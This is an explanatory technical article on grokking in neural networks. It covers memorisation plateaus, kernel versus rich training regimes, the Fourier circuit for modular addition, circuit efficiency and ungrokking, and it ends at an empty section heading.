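# Why the plateau before grokking matters: early and late training biases and feature learning

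## The memorisation plateau and the ideas needed to explain it

Grokking is generalisation that happens long after a machine-learning model has fitted its training data. The model first gets nearly all of its training examples right but fails on examples held back for testing. Much later, with the same data and training procedure, its test accuracy climbs, often steeply. The period in between, when training accuracy is high and test accuracy is low, is the memorisation plateau. Researchers first saw grokking in small neural networks trained on arithmetic tables, and have since found it in image classifiers and in some models that are not neural networks. Explanations of grokking differ mainly over what happens inside the network during the plateau.

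### Modular addition and its two accuracy curves

Much of the evidence comes from one task, modular addition, which Google PAIR calls "the fruit fly of grokking". Modular addition replaces a + b with its remainder after division by a fixed whole number p, so sums wrap around as they do on a clock face. With p = 97, for example, 50 + 60 gives 13, and the full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. The experimenter trains a network on a random share of the cells to produce each entry from its row and column, then tests it on the rest.

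The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, so the input doesn't show that 50 comes after 49. A network that has only stored the training cells will be right about a hidden cell roughly one time in 97, while one that computes the sum will be right every time. In a grokking network, training accuracy reaches its maximum early, but test accuracy stays near chance and climbs much later.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, were the first to report this. Their best-known example used division mod 97 rather than addition, with half of the table for training. The model was a small two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach the same level and improved very little before step 100,000. The test loss, a graded measure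 of error, showed changes that accuracy did not, rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On another table, for the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues measured the median time to 99% test accuracy. With 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point of data lengthened that time by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes it five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training cells stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. With plenty of data, the training and test accuracy curves ran close together. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y mod 97, the network never generalised within the step budget, even with 95% of the table, so a long plateau does not guarantee later generalisation.

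A transformer has many parts that might be responsible. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced the effect on modular addition with far fewer of them. Their network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

Here x represents the two symbols, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output is a score for each of the 97 possible answers. They trained on 40% of the pairs with plain gradient descent, using every training pair at every step. Training accuracy reached 100% by about 10⁶ steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. Grokking therefore doesn't require a transformer, an elaborate optimiser, or the randomness that comes from training on small batches.

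### What can still change once the training labels are right

In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) ask what drives generalisation if the training loss is already near zero. A related question is why generalisation takes so long to appear.

The network of Lyu and colleagues has about 299,000 adjustable numbers and only about 3,760 training pairs, so a great many weight settings can fit those pairs exactly. These settings make up the zero-loss set. Their outputs match on every training pair but can differ completely on the hidden pairs. A network can thus move from one fit to another, and change its test accuracy, while its training accuracy stays at 100%.

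Three forces can produce such movement. The first is the remaining training error. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 counts as right, but a residual of 0.1 remains between its output and the target, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. The second is noise from random batches. The third is weight decay, which is easiest to describe in continuous time.

Gradient descent repeatedly replaces the weights w by w − η∇L(w), where L is the training loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the steps become infinitely small and time t counts η times the number of steps, training follows a differential equation, the gradient flow:

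dw/dt = −∇L(w)

For a single weight with loss w²/2, gradient flow has the solution w(t) = w(0)e^(−t). Theorists work with gradient flow because they can often solve the equation, or bound its solution, without following each step.

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights, and so adds a term −λw to the gradient flow. Where the training loss has zero gradient, the weights shrink as e^(−λt) and halve every 0.69/λ units of time. Lyu and colleagues used λ = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.002, which makes the halving time about 3.5 million steps. That falls between the fitting of the training data and the jump in test accuracy. This timing alone doesn't prove that the shrinking weights cause the jump, but they also found that both weaker weight decay and larger starting weights delayed it.

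Even without a penalty, the training procedure and its starting point affect which of the possible fits a model reaches. Suppose the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example is the input (1, 1) with target 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it. Gradient descent on the squared error always changes both weights by the same amount, so it ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0) and at (2.5, −0.5) if it starts from (3, 0). The loss is zero at both endpoints. A procedure's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit.

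We now add a test example, the input (1, −1) with target 0. The weights (1, 1) predict this correctly, whereas (2.5, −0.5) give 3. We start from (3, 0) again, with half the squared error as the loss and weight decay of λ = 0.001. The sum w₁ + w₂ quickly settles near 2, and the training error falls to about 1% of its initial size by time 2.3. Only weight decay acts on the difference w₁ − w₂, which is the prediction on the test example, so it falls as 3e^(−λt). If an answer within 0.5 of the target counts as correct, test accuracy is zero until about time 1,800 and then jumps to 100%, even though the test error shrinks throughout. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir) finds the same two stages for a broad class of losses, with a fast fit followed by a drift that begins at times of order 1/λ.

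### Three possible answers and their advice on early stopping

Practitioners often end training when held-out performance stops improving or the training loss is low enough. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, note that grokking challenges both habits. How much a practitioner loses by stopping on the plateau depends on what is happening in the network at that point.

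One possibility is that the network gradually replaces its internal features, the quantities it computes from the input and then combines into an answer, and that test accuracy rises only when this replacement is well advanced. The best evidence in modular addition is a circuit built from Fourier waves that forms while test accuracy is still flat. If this explanation is right, stopping early loses progress, and a checkpoint saved late in the plateau is more useful than an early one. The experimenter could then decide whether to continue by taking measurements inside the network.

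Slow change with fixed features can produce the same curves. The model with two weights has no internal features to reorganise, yet it groks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with no hidden layers. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Here too, stopping early forfeits progress, but one can often avoid the wait by solving a linear problem directly. Longer training cannot take the model beyond what its fixed features allow. These results establish that a delay alone is not evidence of reorganisation, but not that a transformer learning modular addition works like a linear model.

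The remaining possibility is that the network leaves the plateau by chance. In a self-described speculative blog post, *Grokking Grokking* (2022), Beren Millidge suggested that once a network has fitted its data, the noise of small batches makes it wander at random across the zero-loss set until it reaches a region that generalises. Stopping as soon as the loss reaches zero would then give the test accuracy of whichever zero-loss point training reached first. In a follow-up, *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), Millidge conceded that he had given no reason why the walk should end in good regions and stay there. He proposed that noise tends to push weights towards flatter parts of the loss surface, and that these parts take up more of the space.

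Another version of the explanation is that the network must cross a barrier to leave the plateau. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) placed linear networks of several layers in a poor local minimum and let training noise move them out. Escape took about 5,500 passes through the data, compared with about 10 for a network with an ordinary random start. The logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate, as the physics of barrier crossing predicts. But Ersoy and Wiesner had to place the networks in the minimum by hand, and the ordinary random start avoided it. Their networks also could not memorise the training sample, so the result is only loosely related to the plateau in modular addition.

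If the chance of escaping over a barrier doesn't depend on how long a run has waited, a run that has waited a million steps is no closer to generalising than one that has waited a thousand. Restarting it in the same trap would not change the expected wait, and ten parallel runs should produce a first escape in about a tenth of the average time. Bertolotti and Cazzola report that Barak and colleagues looked for such a speed-up in networks learning sparse parity, the task of telling whether a few relevant bits in a string add up to an odd number. They found no speed-up, and no lucky starting weights or data orderings.

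In modular arithmetic, too, chance looks like a poor explanation for how networks leave the plateau. The run by Lyu and colleagues had no batch noise to drive an escape. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, varied weight decay λ over six levels and found that the length of the plateau fell roughly as λ^(−1.23), which suggests steady drift more than luck. None of Yang's three runs without weight decay left the plateau. Weight decay cannot be the only cause, however, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example, and Kumar and colleagues saw a two-layer network grok modular addition under plain gradient descent while its weights grew.

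Longer training improves generalisation only if the solution it reaches late suits the data better than the earlier one. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task on which a network reached 100% test accuracy early and then, after much more training, fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking.

### Margins and homogeneous networks

Comparing two solutions that both fit the training data requires a finer measure than accuracy. A classifier gives each class a score, and the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the next highest scores 3, the margin is 2. Accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as margins grow, which is one reason the weights keep changing after accuracy reaches 100%.

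In many common networks, scaling up all the weights changes the margin without changing any prediction. These networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed number L. The two-layer network above is homogeneous with L = 2, so doubling all its weights turns scores of 5 and 3 into 20 and 12 and raises the margin from 2 to 8. Because a margin means little unless the size of the weights is fixed, theorists look for the largest margin at a given size or, equivalently, for the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

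Lyu and colleagues point out that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every weight size. Small weights therefore cannot improve generalisation by restricting the network to simple functions. If weight decay improves test accuracy, it must do so by changing the course of training so that the weights end up pointing in a different direction.

### The linearised model and the two regimes

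Whether features change is a question about how one training example affects the others. Suppose the network takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared error on an input x′. The weights move along ∇f(w, x′), the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The output on another input x then changes in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′)

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), named in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). For the one-weight model f = wx, the kernel equals xx′, so inputs 2 and 3 give 6 whatever the value of w. For f = uvx, the simplest two-layer network, it equals (u² + v²)xx′, which changes as u and v change.

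Now let training start from weights w₀. For any one input, Taylor's theorem gives

f(w) = f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀) + ½(w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀) + …

where H holds the second derivatives at w₀. If the weights stay close enough to w₀, the terms from H onwards are negligible, which leaves the linearised model:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀)

The linearised model can still be a complicated function of the input x, because ∇f(w₀) depends on x, but it is linear in the weights. The entries of ∇f(w₀) act as fixed features, and training only changes how much each one contributes. Since this gradient stays fixed during training, so does the NTK.

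A rough calculation shows when this holds. Let R be the gap between the starting output and the target, g the size of the gradient, and h the size of H. To close the gap, the weights must move about R/g. Over that distance the gradient changes by about hR/g, which is a fraction hR/g² of its original size. Training stays close to the linearised model when this fraction is small. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) set out this criterion in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*.

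Multiplying the network's output by an output scale κ makes both g and h κ times larger, so the fraction falls as 1/κ. Multiplying the starting weights of a homogeneous network by an initialisation scale α multiplies g by α^(L−1) and h by α^(L−2), so the fraction falls as 1/α^L. In a two-layer network, making the starting weights ten times larger therefore has the same effect as an output scale of 100. In both cases a tiny movement of the weights produces a large change in the output, and the network fits its data before its features have to move. The argument assumes that R does not also grow. To ensure this, Lyu and colleagues set the output layer to zero at the start when they enlarged the starting weights, and Kumar and colleagues subtracted the starting output. Great width can also keep a network near its linearised model.

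The two-layer toy model shows how large the difference can be. Take f = uv − a² on the single input 1, with target 1 and both weights starting at a, so the initial output is zero. A perfect fit needs u² = a² + 1. If a = 10, each weight moves from 10 to about 10.05, and the NTK rises from 200 to 202, or 1%. If a = 0.1, each weight grows about tenfold, and the NTK grows to 101 times its initial value.

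The NTK barely changes during training in the kernel regime, also called lazy training, while in the rich regime, or feature learning, the features change to suit the task. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed in simple homogeneous models how the scale of the starting weights moves training from one regime to the other, and how that affects generalisation.

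Fixed features can fit the training data and still be wrong for the task. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate a function built from three neurons in 100 dimensions, and test performance was worse when the initial weights were larger. For modular addition, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues show in *Why Do You Grok?* that networks in the kernel regime that treat all symbols alike need at least a constant fraction of all input pairs to generalise, while networks that have left this regime can generalise from far fewer pairs.

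A network can leave the regime it started in. The linearised model is accurate only while the weights are near w₀, and weight decay keeps pulling them away. Even without weight decay, training with cross-entropy can eventually move a network out of the kernel regime. Kumar and colleagues propose that grokking is this transition happening late in training, where the network first fits its training data with its initial features and generalises once it has learned better ones.

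## The circuit that forms while test accuracy is flat

Researchers know what a network trained on modular addition computes once it has generalised, so they can check directly whether its features change during the plateau. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a trained transformer and found a circuit, a set of weights that together carry out a recognisable procedure. They then looked for traces of the circuit earlier in training, while test accuracy was still flat.

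Their one-layer transformer added pairs of numbers mod 113, so there were 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it on 30% of the pairs with weight decay of λ = 1. Every step used all the training pairs, so each step was one epoch, or one pass through the training data. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

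A transformer first turns each symbol into an embedding, a list of learned numbers. In the finished network these lists contain sines and cosines, which place the symbols in order around a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle

θ(a) = 2πka/p

Increasing a by p adds a whole number of turns and leaves the position unchanged, so angles wrap around exactly as modular sums do. The middle of the network combines the sines and cosines using the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

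cos(θ(a) + θ(b)) = cos θ(a) cos θ(b) − sin θ(a) sin θ(b)

sin(θ(a) + θ(b)) = sin θ(a) cos θ(b) + cos θ(a) sin θ(b)

The output weights then compare this total with the angle of each possible answer c, giving c the score cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, frequency k = 1 and the sum 5 + 4, which leaves a remainder of 2. One unit corresponds to 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 5 has the angle 257.1° and 4 has the angle 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The identities give

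cosine of the total: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.22

sine of the total: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.97

The angle with this cosine and sine is 102.9°, the angle of 2, so answer 2 scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the other answers score below zero.

The margin in this example is 0.38. With p = 113, the positions on the circle are much closer together, and the highest-scoring wrong answers at any single frequency score 0.998, so the margin is less than 0.002. The network gets a larger margin by adding several frequencies. At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 above and 8 below the right one. These two answers score −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two waves add up to nearly zero for them and to 2 for the right answer. Answers 16 away still score highly at both frequencies, but a third frequency, 52, is negative for them and lowers their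 total.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. They confirmed the circuit with ablations, which delete part of a network's computation and measure the effect. Deleting any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, and deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the test loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

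### Restricted loss, excluded loss and three phases of training

For each possible answer, the network's scores over the whole addition table form a 113 × 113 grid. A Fourier transform rewrites that grid as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures by deleting some of the waves.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the network's outputs except a constant and the waves at the key frequencies. It is low if the circuit can do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only the waves at the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training cells, where it is low if the network can fit its training data without the circuit. Neither measure changes the network's weights.

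The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Training and test loss both flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

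The plateau begins during memorisation, as soon as training accuracy is high, lasts through all of circuit formation, and ends early in cleanup. For about 8,000 epochs, training and test loss stay flat while excluded loss climbs. This means the network's fit to its training cells depends increasingly on the key frequencies, even though its answers on those cells do not change. The sum of the squared weights also falls over this period, then falls faster during cleanup.

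Test accuracy lags behind the circuit because the memorised part of the network still affects its answers on the hidden cells. Suppose that on one hidden cell the memorising weights put a wrong answer 6 points ahead of the right one. If the circuit's margin for the right answer grows from 0 to 5, the network still gives the wrong answer. It switches once the circuit's margin exceeds the wrong answer's lead, either because the margin grows or because the lead shrinks. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that restricting the network to the key frequencies improved its accuracy during training, before training had removed the other components.

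Four more runs from different random starts went through the same phases. All five finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs.

### What the ablations establish

The ablations are strong evidence that the finished network depends on the key frequencies, because it fails without them and performs better when only they are kept. Excluded loss shows that, at least in this transformer, the network was already reorganising during the plateau. Its dependence on the key frequencies grew steadily for thousands of epochs, which would not have happened if training had reached the circuit by random search.

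However, these measures rely on five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network and then applied to earlier stages of training. Someone watching a run in progress would not know which of the 56 possible frequencies to keep or, on an unfamiliar task, that frequencies mattered. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss for all 56 and taking the largest value. This doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance, but it does require knowing the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues also have no threshold for predicting when test accuracy will jump, so measures for use during training need a different basis.

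Hindsight matters even more on other tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to compose permutations of five objects. They found that the Fourier circuit is a special case of a general algorithm that represents each element by a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, whose entries are sines and cosines. Networks trained from different random starts used different matrices and developed them in different orders. In their main run, one component appeared around epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000.

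A Fourier filter also does not separate the circuit cleanly from the memorised answers. Both favour the same answer on a training cell, so some of the memorised contribution can pass through the filter. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about a closely related measure. In the run by Nanda and colleagues, though, restricted loss stayed high while the network was memorising its training cells, so leakage alone probably doesn't explain why restricted loss fell later.

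Ablations also cannot show why the circuit grows. Nanda and colleagues suspected weight decay, because the weights shrank as the circuit formed. When they trained the transformer without it, the model did not grok and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights could not. Some form of regularization seems necessary in this set-up, though other networks have grokked without weight decay.

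### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain why one solution replaces another by comparing the weight norm each one needs. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores for correct answers from small weights, which keeps both the cross-entropy and the weight-decay penalty low. This is close to having a large margin at a fixed weight norm.

On this account, grokking occurs when a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both fit the training data, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly. The network learns the memorising circuit first, and weight decay later shifts it towards the generalising one.

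A small calculation shows how strong the shift can be. Suppose that both circuits produce the same scores on the training data, and let w_G and w_M be the strengths of the generalising and memorising circuits. The training loss then depends only on the total w_G + w_M. Let P_G and P_M be the weight norms that the circuits need at strength 1. Because the output of a homogeneous network grows as the L-th power of its weights, a circuit of strength w needs weights w^(1/L) times as large. The weight-decay penalty is therefore proportional to

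w_G^(2/L) P_G² + w_M^(2/L) P_M²

For L below 2, the cheapest way to reach a given total satisfies

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2L/(2−L))

For L of 2 or more, the cheapest choice gives all the strength to the more efficient circuit.

Varma and colleagues simulated this model with L = 1.2 and a memorising circuit that needed twice the norm of the generalising circuit, for which the formula gives a ratio of 8 to 1. They started the generalising circuit from a much smaller weight so that it grew more slowly. It became significant only around step 2,500 and then displaced the memorising circuit, while the total norm fell. When the generalising circuit was less efficient than the memorising one, it never grew. When both circuits could grow equally fast, test loss followed training loss from the start and there was no grokking. The simulated circuits were fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths,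 so the simulation shows that the three conditions are sufficient for grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

The amount of training data matters because a memorising circuit has to store every additional example, whereas a circuit that adds correctly already handles it. Memorising should therefore require a smaller weight norm than adding when the dataset is very small, and a larger one when it is large. The two circuits are equally efficient at the critical dataset size, which should not change with the strength of weight decay because it depends on how their norms compare.

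To test how the size of the weights a network needs depends on the size of its dataset, Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the mod 113 table with random labels, which a network can only memorise. They compared these with networks trained on large shares of the true table, where Fourier waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the output scores. To reach the same scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the generalising networks did not. Results varied widely between random starts, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

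### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency decides which circuit survives, a network that has generalised should stop generalising when its dataset becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table and then continued training on a small subset of it, so the networks saw no new or contradictory examples. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but below a certain subset size test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The fall was sharp and came at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. Ungrokking also occurred on many of the nine other tasks they tested.

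This result separates the effect of a circuit's efficiency from the difficulty of learning it. If the plateau lasted only because the generalising circuit was hard to learn, a network that had already learned the circuit should keep it.

Near the critical size, the two circuits might coexist, and test accuracy would then rise late and only partway. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking, which their theory permits but doesn't require. They ran ten random starts at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 cells, and at least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in this state. One run levelled off at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. With 1,532 training cells, one network's test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then reached 100% as the weight norm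 suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues speculate that a more efficient version of the circuit had formed.

Nanda and colleagues had trained a very similar transformer on 20% of the same table, about 2,550 cells, and saw no grokking in 40,000 epochs. Networks trained on fewer cells can generalise after millions of epochs, so that run may have failed only because it stopped too early.

The critical size is less definite than the theory suggests. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 cells, whereas networks that had already generalised fell to the same level with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues accept that the concept is oversimplified, because initialisation and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

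Their explanation also relies on weight decay. They suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent may have a similar effect without weight decay, but they did not test this. They also do not explain why the generalising circuit develops slowly, so efficiency explains where training ends better than it explains how long the plateau lasts. In one run they followed in detail, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. The Fourier part of the correct score overtook the remainder by step 1,500, but test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. Their measure tends to overstate the Fourier part, so the true crossover may have come later.

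### Sparse subnetworks and competing frequencies

Early progress is less visible in sparse parity. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on the parity of three relevant bits out of 40. They removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same, and counted those that remained. During the plateau, the predictions depended on a dense subnetwork with many neurons. After the transition, six or eight neurons were enough. These neurons' weights were about as large as the others' until shortly before test accuracy rose, when they grew rapidly and the others' shrank. Weight size would therefore have given little warning of the transition, though it is a coarse measure and could miss changes in what a neuron responds to.

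For modular addition, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, work out how individual neurons come to specialise. They studied a two-layer network in which every neuron starts with random weights, and therefore with a mixture of all frequencies. At one frequency, let A be the amplitude of the wave in the neuron's input weights and φ its phase, meaning how far the wave is shifted. Let B and ψ be the amplitude and phase in the output weights. If the neuron squares its input, its contribution to the score of answer c includes a term proportional to

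cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c) + D), where D = 2φ − ψ

This term peaks at the right answer only if the misalignment D is zero. While the weights are small, the frequencies do not affect one another, and under gradient flow each follows

dA/dt ≈ 2pAB cos D

dB/dt ≈ pA² cos D

while A²B sin D stays constant. Growth and alignment therefore go together. If both amplitudes double, for example, sin D falls to an eighth of its earlier value. Larger amplitudes also grow faster, so a small early lead becomes a large one. The frequency that starts with large amplitudes and little misalignment comes to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, since the random starting weights determine the winner. Different neurons end up with different frequencies and phases, and when the network adds their outputs, most of the unwanted terms cancel.

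The proofs mainly concern neurons that square their input, and they assume training on the complete table, with no hidden cells and so no plateau. He et al. studied grokking experimentally, using ReLU neurons, addition mod 23, 75% of the table for training and weight decay of λ = 2. When memorisation ended, around step 2,200, each neuron already had a leading frequency with roughly aligned phases, plus noise at other frequencies. Over the next several thousand steps, the leading frequencies kept growing while weight decay removed the noise, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

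Test accuracy in this run was already about 70% when memorisation ended. The network first adds the embeddings of a and b, so it gives 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 the same answer. About 72% of the hidden cells have their mirror image in the training set, and the network failed completely on the others. Merrill and colleagues saw a similar effect in a transformer, whose test accuracy on modular addition before grokking matched the share of hidden cells it could answer by swapping the two numbers. Its test accuracy on division, where order matters, was near zero. A plateau above chance can come from a simple symmetry and is not necessarily evidence of the Fourier circuit.

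Nanda and colleagues date the start of the circuit later than He and colleagues do. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the key frequencies played no part during memorisation, and the weights shrank as the circuit formed. In He and colleagues' two-layer network, the frequencies emerged during memorisation, and the weights were still growing when test loss fell. The two-layer experiment used a smaller modulus, a larger share of the data for training and a simpler architecture, any of which could explain the difference. A falling weight norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a generalising circuit is forming.

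## An effective theory of how embeddings become ordered

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied a model much simpler than a transformer to explain why a generalising solution can develop slowly. They argue that the network generalises once its embeddings settle into an arrangement that matches the arithmetic, and that the choice of training examples determines how fast they settle. They call this an effective theory, a physics term for a small set of equations that describes a system's behaviour while leaving out most of its parts.

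### A decoder that reads the sum of two embeddings

The task is ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to p − 1, without wrapping around. The model gives each number i a trainable embedding E_i, adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and passes the total to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer:

(i, j) → Dec(E_i + E_j)

The order of the inputs makes no difference, so there are p(p + 1)/2 distinct examples. In one version of the task, the target for each answer is a fixed random vector, so the decoder cannot predict an unfamiliar answer from its neighbours.

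Suppose E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. The decoder then receives the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so it must give the same output. If it has learned from training that 6 + 8 is 14, it also gets 5 + 9 right. If the embeddings lie in a plane, the four points are the corners of a parallelogram, with 5 and 9 at opposite corners. Liu and colleagues therefore call (i, j, m, n) a parallelogram whenever E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n, up to a small tolerance.

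Training forces parallelograms to form under two conditions. The network must fit its training data exactly, and its decoder must be injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Take two training pairs with the same sum, i + j = m + n, and let Y be the target for that sum. The exact fit gives

Dec(E_i + E_j) = Y = Dec(E_m + E_n)

An injective decoder can produce Y from only one input, so E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n. Two training pairs with different sums cannot form a parallelogram, because the decoder would need to give two outputs for one input.

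The demanding assumption is that the decoder is injective. A flexible decoder can learn to map different inputs to the same output. It can then fit the training data however the embeddings are arranged, which is what memorisation means in this model.

The representation quality index (RQI) measures how ordered the embeddings are. If P₀ is the set of all parallelograms consistent with correct addition, and P(R) is the subset present in the embeddings R, then

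RQI = |P(R)| / |P₀|

Embeddings spaced evenly along a line have an RQI of 1, and random embeddings almost always have an RQI of 0. Liu and colleagues also used the embeddings to predict accuracy, counting a held-out pair as correct if it formed a parallelogram with a training pair. For one-dimensional embeddings, the prediction closely matched the measured accuracy. The index is too strict for embeddings with many dimensions, because a decoder can ignore the disordered dimensions.

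### The grokking rate

To describe how the embeddings move, Liu and colleagues replaced the real training loss with an effective loss that leaves out the decoder:

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀ / Z₀

Here ℓ₀ is the average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over all cases in which two training pairs have the same sum, and Z₀ is the sum of |E_k|² over all the embeddings. Each pair of equal sums acts like a spring that pulls E_i + E_j and E_m + E_n together. Dividing by Z₀ prevents the embeddings from lowering the loss by all shrinking to zero. If the decoder is linear and learns infinitely slowly, the real loss also makes two examples with the same target attract each other with a force proportional to the distance between them.

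Because ℓ₀ is quadratic, the embeddings follow a linear equation:

dR/dt = −HR

The matrix H holds the second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀. The full gradient flow has another term that keeps Z₀ constant, but that term only rescales all the embeddings by a common factor and leaves their relative positions unchanged.

Each eigenvector of H is a pattern of displacements that shrinks as e^(−μt), where μ is its eigenvalue. Two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole arrangement breaks no parallelogram. The grokking rate is the third-smallest eigenvalue, μ₃, which is the smallest that can be positive. If μ₃ is positive, the embeddings must end up evenly spaced, and the slowest error shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(ημ₃) steps, where η is the embeddings' learning rate. If μ₃ is zero, the training data leave at least one more aspect of the arrangement undetermined.

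The numbers 0 to 3 make a small example, with one-dimensional embeddings and Z₀ = 1. Let the training pairs be (0,2), (1,1), (0,3) and (2,2). Only the first two have the same sum, so there is one parallelogram:

ℓ₀ = (E₀ − 2E₁ + E₂)²

The eigenvalues of H are 0, 0, 0 and 12, so μ₃ = 0. Training places 1 midway between 0 and 2, but the position of 3 remains arbitrary.

Now add the pair (1,2), which has the same sum as (0,3):

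ℓ₀ = ½[(E₀ − 2E₁ + E₂)² + (E₀ + E₃ − E₁ − E₂)²]

The eigenvalues become 0, 0, 5 − √5 and 5 + √5, so μ₃ ≈ 2.76. Both brackets go to zero, and subtracting the first from the second gives E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂. The held-out pair (1,3) now gives the decoder the same input as the training pair (2,2), and the model answers it correctly.

Adding (1,3) to the training set gives no new information about the arrangement, but it adds a third spring and raises μ₃ to 4. With η = 0.001, the time 1/(ημ₃) falls from about 362 steps to 250. Extra data can speed up the ordering even when the existing data already determine the arrangement.

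Liu and colleagues compared the theory with networks trained to add the numbers 0 to 9. The embeddings followed similar paths in the theory and the networks, and in both they became evenly spaced after about 3/(ημ₃) steps, when the slowest-decaying error should have fallen to 5% of its initial size. More training data shortened the time to reach an RQI of 0.95, as predicted, but the agreement was only qualitative.

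The theory measures time from the start of training rather than from when the network fits its data. A plateau appears only if the decoder fits the training pairs before the embeddings are ordered. During the plateau, the disorder keeps shrinking exponentially, but test accuracy can stay low until the remaining disorder is too small to affect the decoder's answers.

### Why the 40% threshold is not universal

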